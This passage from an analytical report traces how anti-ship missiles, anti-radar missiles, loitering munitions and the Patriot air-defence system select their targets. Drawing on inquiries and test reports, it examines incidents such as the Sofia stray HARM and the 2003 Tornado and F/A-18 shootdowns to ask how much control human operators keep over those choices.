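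The deadliest of the four also happened during an exercise. On 10 May 2020, a missile from the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* hit the *Konarak*, an Iranian navy support ship, in the Gulf of Oman, killing 19 sailors and injuring 15. Iranian state media reported that the *Konarak* had been placing a practice target and had not yet moved far enough away from it. This account suggests that the missile's seeker detected two echoes close together and homed in on the wrong one, but the result would have been the same if the frigate's crew had aimed at the wrong echo.

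There is no good reason to think the seeker was faulty in any of the four cases. Each missile homed on something that fitted its target profile, which was little more than "a ship". People had made the mistakes earlier, about what was in the water ahead of the missile or, in Taiwan's case, about the console. Better seekers might have saved the freighter and the fishing boat. It is less clear that they would have saved the *Konarak*, unless they had been programmed to identify their own side's ships.

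All four navies kept their missiles in service. The Taiwanese and Iranian accounts blamed crews and their positions, and prosecutors in Taiwan charged three members of the patrol ship's crew. This focus on crews fits the causes, since the missing safeguards were mostly procedural: a second person at the console, a radar sweep of the range just before firing, and a minimum distance from the practice target. But it left the seekers unchanged, so the missiles could still home on an unintended ship if another crew wrongly believed the sea was empty.

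Four accidents over 38 years give no failure rate without the number of firings.

### Recognising a ship by its radar and its shape

TASM's designers would have needed a seeker that rejected most neutral ships. In the worked example, the seeker would have to reject about 94 of every 100 neutral ships, while still accepting the target, for a 250-mile shot on a fresh report to meet as few neutral ships it could mistake for the target as a 60-mile shot does. Two kinds of sensor in newer missiles are meant to help with this.

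Emission sensing is the modern form of the method TASM's receiver used. The missile detects radar signals, measures their frequency and pulse pattern, and compares them with a stored library. This works at long range without revealing the missile, and can distinguish a warship from a tanker long before either is in view. Defense Industry Daily describes a receiver of this kind with which the Tomahawk could home on an enemy ship whose radar was on. A captain can defeat emission sensing by switching the radar off or by using the same commercial navigation radar that merchant ships carry.

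Image matching covers that gap at closer range, because a ship's shape is visible even when the ship is silent. An infrared camera forms a picture of the ship, and software compares the outline, superstructure and hot spots with stored models of known classes. But fog and heavy rain shorten the camera's view, and two ships of the same class look alike even if they belong to different countries.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), a stealthy missile launched from American aircraft, uses both a receiver and a camera, and does not need to switch on a search radar. The crew gives it an area and a type of ship to look for, its receiver finds likely candidates, and its camera makes the final selection. This gives the crew back some control, since they can tell the missile which kind of warship to attack, while an Exocet pilot could specify only a place. But only the missile checks whether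 a ship is truly the target, and that check can be no better than its library.

The Navy keeps changing that library. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) reports that the next version of the missile, C-3, has an updated library and a longer range, and that a first, limited capability is planned for July to September 2026. An updated library changes what the missile will accept as a target, even if the missile looks the same and the crew follows the same steps.

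C-3 is also meant to have radio links that work beyond the horizon, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy F-35C completes first LRASM flight tests for long-range anti-ship strike*. These links may improve accuracy as much as a better seeker would, though an enemy will try to jam them. If the missile receives an update on the target's position when it is 30 miles away, the area in the worked example falls to 11 square nautical miles, with about 0.1 neutral ships in it, regardless of the launch distance. The operator could also use such a link to call off the attack, if the missile accepts an abort order.

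### What the testers have reported

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports on these missiles every year. Its *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* records that the Navy decided to field an upgraded LRASM, version 1.1, in fiscal year 2023 based on a quick assessment. Hardware delays had pushed the full operational test into the following year. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2024 the Navy ran simulations and flight tests, and planned to collect some of its operational data during tests that also served development. The combined report on the missile's performance, which will be classified, was still to come as of mid-2026.

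The Navy accepted version 1.1 of LRASM before the test that was supposed to show how well it worked. GAO had made a similar complaint about TASM four decades earlier. Militaries often field a weapon early when they think they need it soon. The classified results may be good, but people outside the programme have no figures for LRASM like the 17, 53 and eight from the TASM simulation, so they can't say how often it picks the right ship in a crowded sea.

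The Tomahawk is meanwhile returning to the anti-ship role. In a test in January 2015, the destroyer USS *Kidd* fired a land-attack Tomahawk that changed course in flight and hit a moving ship. An aircraft had cued it, according to Fox News' *Tomahawk cruise missile hits moving ship target*, which quotes Work, then deputy secretary of defense, calling this a "potentially game-changing capability for not a lot of cost". gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that the missile put a hole through a container on the deck of a merchant ship. The missile went where the aircraft directed it, much as the Soviet missiles of the 1970s had done, and did not search for the ship itself.

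The version now in production, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, adds a seeker, so it can make the final selection itself, as TASM did. The Tomahawk it is built on also has a satellite link through which operators can redirect it in flight. Neither the details of the seeker nor the division of target selection between seeker and operators is public. At the Tomahawk's full range of about 1,000 miles, the worked example gives an area of more than 12,000 square nautical miles containing some 120 neutral ships, so a missile fired that far without updates would depend almost completely on what its seeker can recognise.

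DOT&E's *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)* found that the Navy had run no operational tests of the Maritime Strike version in fiscal 2024 and had not yet written down its requirements for the missile. The office had too little data to judge whether the missile worked. The Navy had once hoped to have it on submarines that same year. Trevithick (2026) writes in *Black Tomahawk Cruise Missile Reemerges As Navy Marks 10,000th Delivery* that the Navy has been buying seeker kits since at least fiscal 2025, but in December 2026 it was still unclear how many of the missiles it had. Some may already have been used in combat. The destroyer USS *Spruance* fired at least one black-painted Tomahawk at Iran on 28 February 2026, and a Navy briefing had illustrated the anti-ship version with a picture of a dark missile, though the Navy has not confirmed what the paint means.

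## Anti-radar missiles and the munitions that wait for a signal

An anti-radar missile homes in on the transmissions of its target, usually a radar that directs anti-aircraft missiles. A ship can't stop returning a radar echo, but a radar's crew can defeat an anti-radar missile by switching the radar off. During the Second World War, the RAF fitted three Typhoon fighters with receivers for finding German radars, and the German operators stopped transmitting as the aircraft approached. Later designers faced the same problem, and one of their solutions was a weapon that could wait for the radar to come back on.

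### What happens when the radar goes off

A radar antenna concentrates its pulses into a beam. In *Suppression of Enemy Air Defences*, RAF squadron leader Andrew explains that an anti-radar missile has to fly in or close to that beam to receive enough energy to home on. A radar that is tracking an aircraft points its beam at it, so a missile fired from that aircraft starts in the beam and follows it down to the antenna.

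The standard American weapon of this kind since the 1980s has been HARM, the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile. Its top speed is nearly a kilometre a second, so a shot from 40 kilometres away takes at least 40 seconds to arrive. A radar crew that notices the launch can switch off well before then. The missile can keep flying toward the place the signal came from, but if the signal stops early and the estimated direction is wrong by one degree, it will land about 700 metres from the radar, much too far away for its 66-kilogram warhead to damage it.

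Air forces can tolerate many such misses, because a radar that is off can't guide weapons at their aircraft. Pilots announced a HARM launch by saying "Magnum" over the radio, and in the 1991 Gulf War Iraqi operators often switched off their radars when they heard the word, even if no missile had been fired.

### From Shrike to HARM

The Shrike was the first anti-radar missile that American crews used in large numbers. Soviet-built missiles began shooting down American aircraft over North Vietnam in July 1965, and the Shrike went into action in April 1966. Kopp (1998), in *Texas Instruments (Raytheon) AGM-88 HARM*, writes that ground crews had to fit each Shrike before take-off with a seeker tuned to the frequency of the intended radar. People therefore fixed the class of target when they chose the seeker, and a pilot who met a different kind of radar had the wrong missile for it.

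HARM, which entered service in 1983, replaced the tuned seeker with a receiver that covered a wide range of frequencies and a computer that recognised types of radar by the timing of their pulses. The target profile was now stored as a library in software. *HARM Missile*, a US Navy training text, lists the missile's three basic modes, and Kopp describes how they work.

| Mode | What the crew has at launch | What the missile does |
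| --- | --- | --- |
| Target of opportunity | The missile's own seeker is receiving the radar | Homes on that radar |
| Self-protect | The aircraft's warning receiver has picked up a threatening radar, in any direction | Turns toward the threat ranked highest and homes on it |
| Pre-briefed | A position where a radar is, or might be | Flies there on autopilot and homes if a matching radar transmits |

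In target-of-opportunity mode, the missile locks on to a radar before launch, but the pilot's choice holds only while that radar keeps transmitting. According to Kopp, if the radar stops transmitting in any of the modes, the missile automatically looks for the next most important one so that the shot isn't wasted. A missile correctly fired at the radar the pilot selected can therefore hit a different one.

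In the pre-briefed mode, the target's position may come from a receiver on the aircraft that has just located a working radar, or from intelligence about a site that is silent and could be empty. Andrew calls firing at a silent site the least preferable way to use HARM, since nobody has confirmed that a radar is there, but says that crews have done so extensively.

In such a shot, the pilot chooses a place and a time, and the missile is within reach of the site for perhaps a minute or two. If a radar crew switches on during that time, the missile homes on their radar. If nobody does, it attacks no radar. The enemy operator who switches on a radar therefore takes the last action that determines whether the missile attacks and which radar it attacks. CAPTOR gave a submarine captain a similar role, but the captain did not know about the mine. A radar operator often knows that missiles are in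 the air and has to choose between keeping the radar off, which leaves the site unable to fire, and becoming a target.

Attackers can influence that choice. Andrew describes how the coalition flew drones in 1991 that looked like strike aircraft on Iraqi radar. The Iraqis switched on their radars to meet the attack, and in one wave on the first night the coalition fired more than 200 HARMs at Baghdad's air defences. By the end of the war, the surviving Iraqi crews had learned to shut down their radars whenever they suspected a HARM attack.

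Commanders allowed shots at silent sites largely because they had too few specialist aircraft to escort every bomber. Andrew reports that the practice had only limited success and did more to give bomber crews "a warm and fuzzy feeling" than to suppress missile sites. A HARM that found no signal from its intended target usually flew past it, searching for another signal.

### The house in Sofia

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM landed in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reports NATO's explanation that a Yugoslav radar had locked onto a NATO jet, the pilot fired in self-defence, and the missile strayed after the radar was switched off. It wrecked a house three miles from the city centre. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* says the house was empty and no one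 was hurt. The two reports put the distance from the border at 40 miles and 30 miles.

NATO's account explains why the missile lost its target, but not why it came down in Sofia. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, HARM flies on toward a radar's last known position, which should have kept the missile in Yugoslavia or close to the border. Andrew writes that a HARM that loses its signal flattens its path to search for other transmissions, and glides into the ground if it finds none. That fits the long overshoot better, though the missile may have either run out of energy over Sofia or started to home on something there. NATO was still investigating when the newspapers reported the strike. Some analysts speculated that the Yugoslav crew had deliberately drawn the shot toward the border and then switched off its radar, but they had no evidence.

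The pilot had fired at a radar that was helping to aim a missile at him, which is one of the clearest reasons to shoot in air combat. Bulgaria's interior minister still said the country would sue the pilot for the damage. By the time the missile crossed the border, neither the pilot nor anyone else could steer or stop it.

It was one of several strays. Hansard's *HL Deb 07 June 1999 vol 601 c141WA* (1999) records a British minister's statement that six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria during the campaign, five of them from NATO aircraft, without injuring anyone. The minister did not say how many were HARMs. NATO fired 743 HARMs by Air Force Materiel Command's count, and over 800 by Andrew's. Serb crews switched their radars on late and off quickly, and firing at crews who do this leaves many missiles with no signal to home on. RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002) concludes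 that NATO never fully neutralised the Serb defences.

### Limits on where a missile may strike

Britain already had a missile that handled silent radars differently. ALARM, first used in combat in 1991, flew to a programmed position and waited above it for a radar signal. In one mode it descended by parachute, which it released to attack if the radar came on. If it detected no signal, it fell on the programmed position instead of searching elsewhere. Andrew argues that it should have been the weapon used against silent sites during the Kosovo campaign. He blames its limited use on poor understanding of the missile and on national decision makers who were too cautious about civilian damage. If he is right, their caution limited the use of the missile that was less likely to stray. Although the difference in design was real, Andrew had an interest in the argument because he had served in a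 squadron that flew ALARM.

Restricting ALARM's search also required a position to program into the missile. In 1991, the RAF fired about 120 ALARMs, most in a mode that searched a whole corridor for radars, because crews lacked timely intelligence on the sites' locations.

Later versions of HARM use satellite navigation to limit where the missile can attack. *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, an announcement by the US Navy's NAVAIR, describes impact zones, where the missile may strike, and zones of exclusion, over which it may not search for a signal. In the test it reports, the missile identified a target outside its impact zone and switched to one inside it. FlightGlobal reported a similar test of a US Air Force version, which ignored a transmitting decoy in a zone of exclusion. Such a zone could mark a town, friendly troops or a neutral country.

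These zones let people make part of the decision about which object is hit. When several radars of the same type are close together, a mission planner still can't choose which one the missile hits, but can rule out everything on the wrong side of a line. Fido's designers had done much the same with a depth gauge. A zone drawn along the Bulgarian border would probably have kept the missile out of Sofia, but someone would have had to think of drawing it before a flight over Yugoslavia.

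A second sensor, by contrast, makes the AARGM more accurate without returning any decision to a person. This successor to the HARM, which the US Navy and Italy developed together, homes on a radar's transmissions and then switches on its own small radar, which can find a missile site's vehicles even after they stop transmitting. Software now picks the vehicle to hit, and the enemy crew loses the one action that used to save them, switching off their radar. The missile also transmits a report on its hit, but too late for anyone to change the outcome.

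*AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), records that two of the missile's eight live shots with upgraded software hit nothing of tactical significance. The Navy fielded that software in July 2017 without completing operational testing. A longer-range version, AARGM-ER, succeeded in one of three test shots in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*. The Navy planned to declare it ready for use in the last three months of 2026, before its formal operational test had begun.

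### Harpy

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area waiting for a target and then dives on it. It is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead and an anti-radar seeker, and crews launch it from a box on a truck. It flies to a set area and circles there for more than two hours, comparing the signals it receives with a library of radar signals. When one matches, it dives on the source. Switching the radar off during the dive only postpones the attack, because the Harpy can pull up and go back to circling.

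Suppose a crew switches on its radar at random moments, once every two hours on average. A HARM that flies for two minutes has a less than 2 percent chance of being in the air when the radar comes on. A Harpy that circles for two and a half hours has about a 71 percent chance.

The same reasoning applies to transmitters the planners did not expect. A friendly unit may move into the area and turn on its radar, or a mobile enemy radar may park beside a hospital. After two hours, what the crew knows about the area may be badly out of date, and the original Harpy has no camera to let anyone on the ground check.

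Harpy operators choose the library, the area and the time of launch. The weapon then selects an individual radar, checks that it is a valid target, and determines when to attack. Scharre and Horowitz therefore treat it as an autonomous weapon, unlike HARM, which crews fire at a particular radar they know about. That contrast is fair for most HARM shots but much weaker for a shot at a silent site, where the crew may know of no working radar and the main remaining difference is that HARM has to come down within minutes.

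Israel sold the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others. The sale to China led to a serious diplomatic dispute in 2004 and 2005, when the United States objected to Israel upgrading the weapons. Its concern was that China would have a better weapon, and hardly that a machine would be choosing the targets.

### Harop and its operator

The same company's Harop, which appeared in public in about 2009, added a camera and a radio link. An operator watches the video, picks a target, sends the munition into its dive, and can call the dive off. A person can therefore make all the decisions that the Harpy had automated. The Harop can still home on radar signals, and the company kept selling versions of the Harpy alongside it.

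So the shift toward weapons that select their own targets reversed here, probably because an operator made the weapon more useful. A Harpy cannot attack a radar that stays off or a target that has no radar. With a camera, an operator can attack a silent launcher, a truck or a building. In April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a drone widily identified as an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, killing seven people, according to Armenian officials. A Harpy would not have attacked the bus. Adding an operator brought back human judgement about each target, but it also removed the limit that had restricted the weapon to active radars.

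Outsiders can't easily tell how much the operator decides. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions for *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), and one of their main concerns was uncertainty about how people control individual attacks. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) writes that militaries usually operate these weapons with human approval, but that the weapons appear to have the potential to apply force without it. She also cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some without human approval in the final stage of an attack. If the approval requirement is a software setting, an army could remove it without visibly changing the weapon.

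Bode also doubts that requiring an operator's approval guarantees much. Whether operators must authorise each strike or only supervise, with a few seconds to veto it, people tend to trust an automated system's output over their own judgement, especially under pressure. An operator who confirms whatever the software has outlined on the screen may be, in Bode's word, "ornamental". The evidence for this comes from research on automation in general. It is a good reason to measure how often loitering-munition operators reject a proposed target, but no military seems to have published such a figure.

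Her brief also points to decisions made long before the operator sees a picture, including how engineers prepared the data. For the Harpy, nearly all the human judgement comes at this earlier stage.

### Is a radar an unusually safe target?

The target profile gives defenders of anti-radar weapons a strong argument. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles has a distinctive signal, and civilians have no reason to own one. Ships' echoes and engine noise are much more ambiguous. A Harpy with a well-made library should hit fewer bystanders than a seeker of similar quality that homes in on warm vehicles. The record of HARM is at least consistent with that, since thousands have been fired with few known civilian casualties.

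The argument depends on the library, which people can change. Kopp notes that users can program the newer HARMs to attack air-traffic-control and weather radars. There may be military reasons to do this, since an air force can use a civilian radar to watch for attackers, but the seeker's profile is then no longer purely military. Even a correct match gives no information about who is near the radar, as with the radar on a school roof.

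A signal is also poor evidence of whose radar it is. In 1991, the crew of an American F-4G mistook a B-52's tail-gun radar for an Iraqi anti-aircraft site and fired a HARM, which damaged the bomber but hurt no one. In 2003, an American F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto the jet. Humans made both mistakes, and they had more information than a Harpy has. Neutral countries may also own the same equipment as the enemy. Bulgaria and Yugoslavia both had Soviet-built air defences in 1999, so a library that listed Yugoslavia's radars would have listed some of Bulgaria's.

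## Patriot: from a mode not to be used to the normal setting

Homing torpedoes and missiles took over judgements that crews used to make. In Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, a computer in a van near the launchers took over most of them instead. A radar tracks everything in its part of the sky, and the computer sorts the tracks into aircraft and various kinds of missile and works out which ones to shoot at. The PAC-3 interceptor, which was new in 2003, uses its own seeker only for the final approach.

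Patriot matters here because its small steps are the best documented. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s and argued in 1992 against relying on its automatic mode. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army asked his laboratory to find out why. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the whole history. Hawley has a stake in this history, since in his account he gave the right warning and the Army ignored it. Official inquiries support much of what he reports about 2003, but the earlier steps rest mostly on his recollection and his review of old test reports.

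### Two modes

In semi-automatic mode, the computer can recommend a target, but nothing fires until an operator consents. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor already in the air.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto it. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes fit levels five and six respectively. Although these levels are adjacent, an operator who does nothing, through confusion or distraction, prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

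In both modes, the computer first classifies each object. In semi-automatic mode, an operator can check that classification and choose when to fire. In automatic mode, the computer determines both the classification and the timing, and the operator can only call off the attack.

Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was nearly all or nothing. Crews had few ways to influence the computer's reasoning partway through, such as keeping control of one doubtful step while the computer handled the rest of the engagement.

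### How the automatic mode became normal

Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorised it to start, the computer largely ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because people would accept very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where a track is much easier to misidentify.

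Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode from the start. Studies that Hawley worked on suggested otherwise, at least for attacks by aircraft, because the rules were "brittle", meaning that they failed in unusual or ambiguous situations. Engineers had included the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode, but crews could still switch it on.

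From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, and Iraq fired such missiles, known as Scuds, in the 1991 Gulf War. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for an operator to work through each part of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. This step looks defensible, because the studies behind the 1984 guidance had concerned aircraft, and a ballistic missile is harder to stop by hand and less like a friendly jet.

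According to Hawley, the Army came home from the short war very pleased with Patriot, grew complacent and began to trust the automatic mode more than it deserved. No Patriot had hit a friendly aircraft, but there were anecdotal reports of near misses. The system's success against Scuds was also in dispute, though Hawley leaves that argument aside. The physicist Theodore Postol told a congressional committee in April 1992 that film of the engagements indicated high miss rates.

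That year he summarised the research on people and automation in a paper for the air defence community. He also tried, without success, to persuade the developers of the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode. In the following years the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

Warning signs in Patriot's own tests also had little effect. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviews two decades of assessments by the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers. A series of tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this, and operators' training did not cover it. The assessors went on checking controls, displays and symbols as though crews still ran the system by hand. When tests exposed human errors, officials tended to call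 them isolated training problems that could be fixed later, but they mostly went unfixed. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

In 2007 Hawley wrote that developers and users gradually "edged into" this situation, as each upgrade moved crews a little further from operating the system toward supervising it. In 2017 he wrote that the Army had chosen its course after the Gulf War. Both accounts are probably right. Officers chose to keep using a mode that seemed to have worked, but nobody decided that crews should stop checking the computer's conclusions. The danger was foreseeable, because Hawley had described it in writing eleven years before the shootdowns.

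### The Tornado

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, records that the role of Patriot units in the March 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar. They were no longer there to shoot at aircraft, and the two they destroyed had appeared in the system as missiles.

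Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began to descend, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

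The British inquiry, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributing factors. Several concern the target profile and the ways of checking it:

- Engineers had based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. A Tornado descending toward its base met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
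- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that gave the crew no warning.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wide picture of the air traffic around them.
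- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights.

The inquiry also criticised the training, which had taught crews to recognise generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. Crews were in the habit of firing early. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which could have saved the aircraft.

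The British inquiry gives the Patriot crew about one minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains the difference. The British figure is safer to use because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's accident recorder. A minute is long enough to phone someone with more information, but this crew had no direct line to headquarters.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes because they allowed the crew to fire at a friendly aircraft that the computer had wrongly classified.

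The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile but does not give the mode. If the system was in semi-automatic mode, someone consented to the launch. That person had the computer's classification, an unanswered IFF query, and years of instruction to trust the system. Consent under those conditions adds little to the computer's classification. Hawley likewise writes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automated one in practice.

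### A second look

In the next error, an F-16 fired a HARM at a Patriot radar because its pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site. No Patriot interceptor was involved, but the Defense Science Board counts the case among the system's three friendly-fire incidents.

Pilots had noticed the danger. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, described the challenges of flying over Iraq in his last e-mail home. Avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). Crews on the ground were seeing missiles that did not exist. A witness told CBS that a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" (The Register, 2004).

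After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode and kept classifying tracks, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch, so that people would again decide whether a track was truly a target and when to strike. They used the launchers to do this because the software offered almost nothing between its two modes.

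On 2 April the arrangement failed, and White died. There are two accounts of how.

In Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries prepared to fire, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it came off standby. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The PAC-3 interceptor then turned on its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

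Central Command's summary gives people a larger part in the launch. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The batteries and the command centre became more confident as they heard each other's reports, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

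So the accounts differ on whether the original track was the jet or nothing, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley studied the investigation reports and spoke with members of the Army's inquiry, and he explains how operators came to see a missile, which is missing from the summary. But he published his detailed version fourteen years later. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and the public record is probably not enough to settle the matter.

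The second look failed in both versions. In Hawley's, the director gave the final consent without realising it, because everyone downstream had left the computer set to treat "ready" as permission. In Central Command's, three groups of people looked, and their agreement misled them. If two radars each produce a false missile track once in a thousand observations and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in a million. But if one cause affects both, such as interference or the same classification rules, the second report may add almost no evidence. The operators seem to have treated the reports as independent.

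The tactical director could still have aborted the interceptor after launch, and Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had enough information to do so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if senior commanders rejected the board's recommendation. The director's case shows that the power to call off an attack is of little use to someone who does not know that anything is wrong with it.

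The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested against one.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

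Patriot did very well as a missile defence. The Defense Science Board reports that units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or killed anyone. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that units held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

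In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board puts the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that almost never misidentifies an aircraft can still be wrong about a large share of the objects it classifies as targets.

If the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, it produces about four false missile tracks over the whole war. With nine real missiles, there are about 13 alarms, of which 4.1 / (4.1 + 9), or 31 percent, are friendly aircraft. The table also shows the results if the system is ten times worse or ten times better, and if the same errors occur in a much heavier attack.

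| False missile tracks | Number in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are friends, 9 real missiles | Share that are friends, 900 real missiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 per 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 per 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |

The error rates are invented, but the middle one is close to what happened. American units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. That is one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 sorties. There must have been more false tracks than that, since crews did not fire at every one.

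The number of sorties also understates how often the system had to be right, because many batteries could see the same flight. If each of about 60 units had observed every sortie, there would have been nearly 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false tracks. The board makes the same point and puts the number of possible observations in the millions.

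The last column helps explain why the automatic mode once seemed sensible. Against 900 missiles, a crew that fires at every alarm hits almost nothing but missiles, while a crew that stops to check each alarm may be overwhelmed. The board judged that Patriot crews' trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks like this. That trust became dangerous when the Army took Patriot to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, even if the software was no worse.

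A crew could not have learned this from experience either. Thirteen alarms among 60 units in 30 days is about one alarm per unit every four and a half months. Most operators would see none during the war, and hardly anyone would see enough to notice that a third were false.

Commanders feared at the time that any of the nine missiles Patriot intercepted might carry chemical weapons, so it is fair to weigh those interceptions against the three deaths. But they support automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, and Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, or a rule that a person must check every one, would have weakened the defence little, because ballistic missiles were the main danger. The F/A-18 is the harder case because the computer classified it as a ballistic missile, the kind of threat Patriot had to engage quickly.

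### The board's remedies

The first of the Defense Science Board's three main recommendations was to repair the encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly. The board said training exercises had shown this many times, and it remained "puzzled" about why the problem never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

It also wanted air defence systems to share their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", because Patriot, radar aircraft and warships lacked the links that military planners tended to assume they used to exchange and compare tracks routinely. The third change was to give operators more control over what a battery did, supported by new software, displays and training.

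Hawley's laboratory had recommended much the same. Hawley has since become more doubtful that putting an operator in charge solves the problem, because he thinks people are bad at supervising automated systems.

### What operators lose when the computer does the work

Major General Michael Vane, the officer who asked Hawley's laboratory for help, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. When something goes wrong, an operator who has only been watching takes longer to notice and to work out what to do.

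Operators who rarely run an engagement by hand also gradually forget how, or never learn, and then lack the knowledge needed to judge whether the computer is right. Hawley compares them with airline pilots who rely too heavily on the autopilot. Simulators help only partly, because the situations in which a person has to step in are unusual and hard to design into an exercise.

Automation can therefore increase the training a crew needs, though managers usually expect the opposite. The Army had acted on that expectation. Its own board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Crews earned their certificates by following procedures correctly, which is a poor test of whether they would question a wrong classification. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts and move them on before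 they became good at the job.

Hawley wants crews to practise on hard and misleading cases until they know when to trust the system, and to stay in the job long enough to build on that knowledge. He also wants developers to test how people and software work together while the design can still change, rather than shortly before the Army accepts it. He still supports using automation against large missile attacks.

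### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to the firing decision and put cases like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach operators to query the computer about why it classified a track as it did. The Army also developed new software, PDB-6, and tried a larger battalion-level team that would take over firing decisions from the two people in the battery's van.

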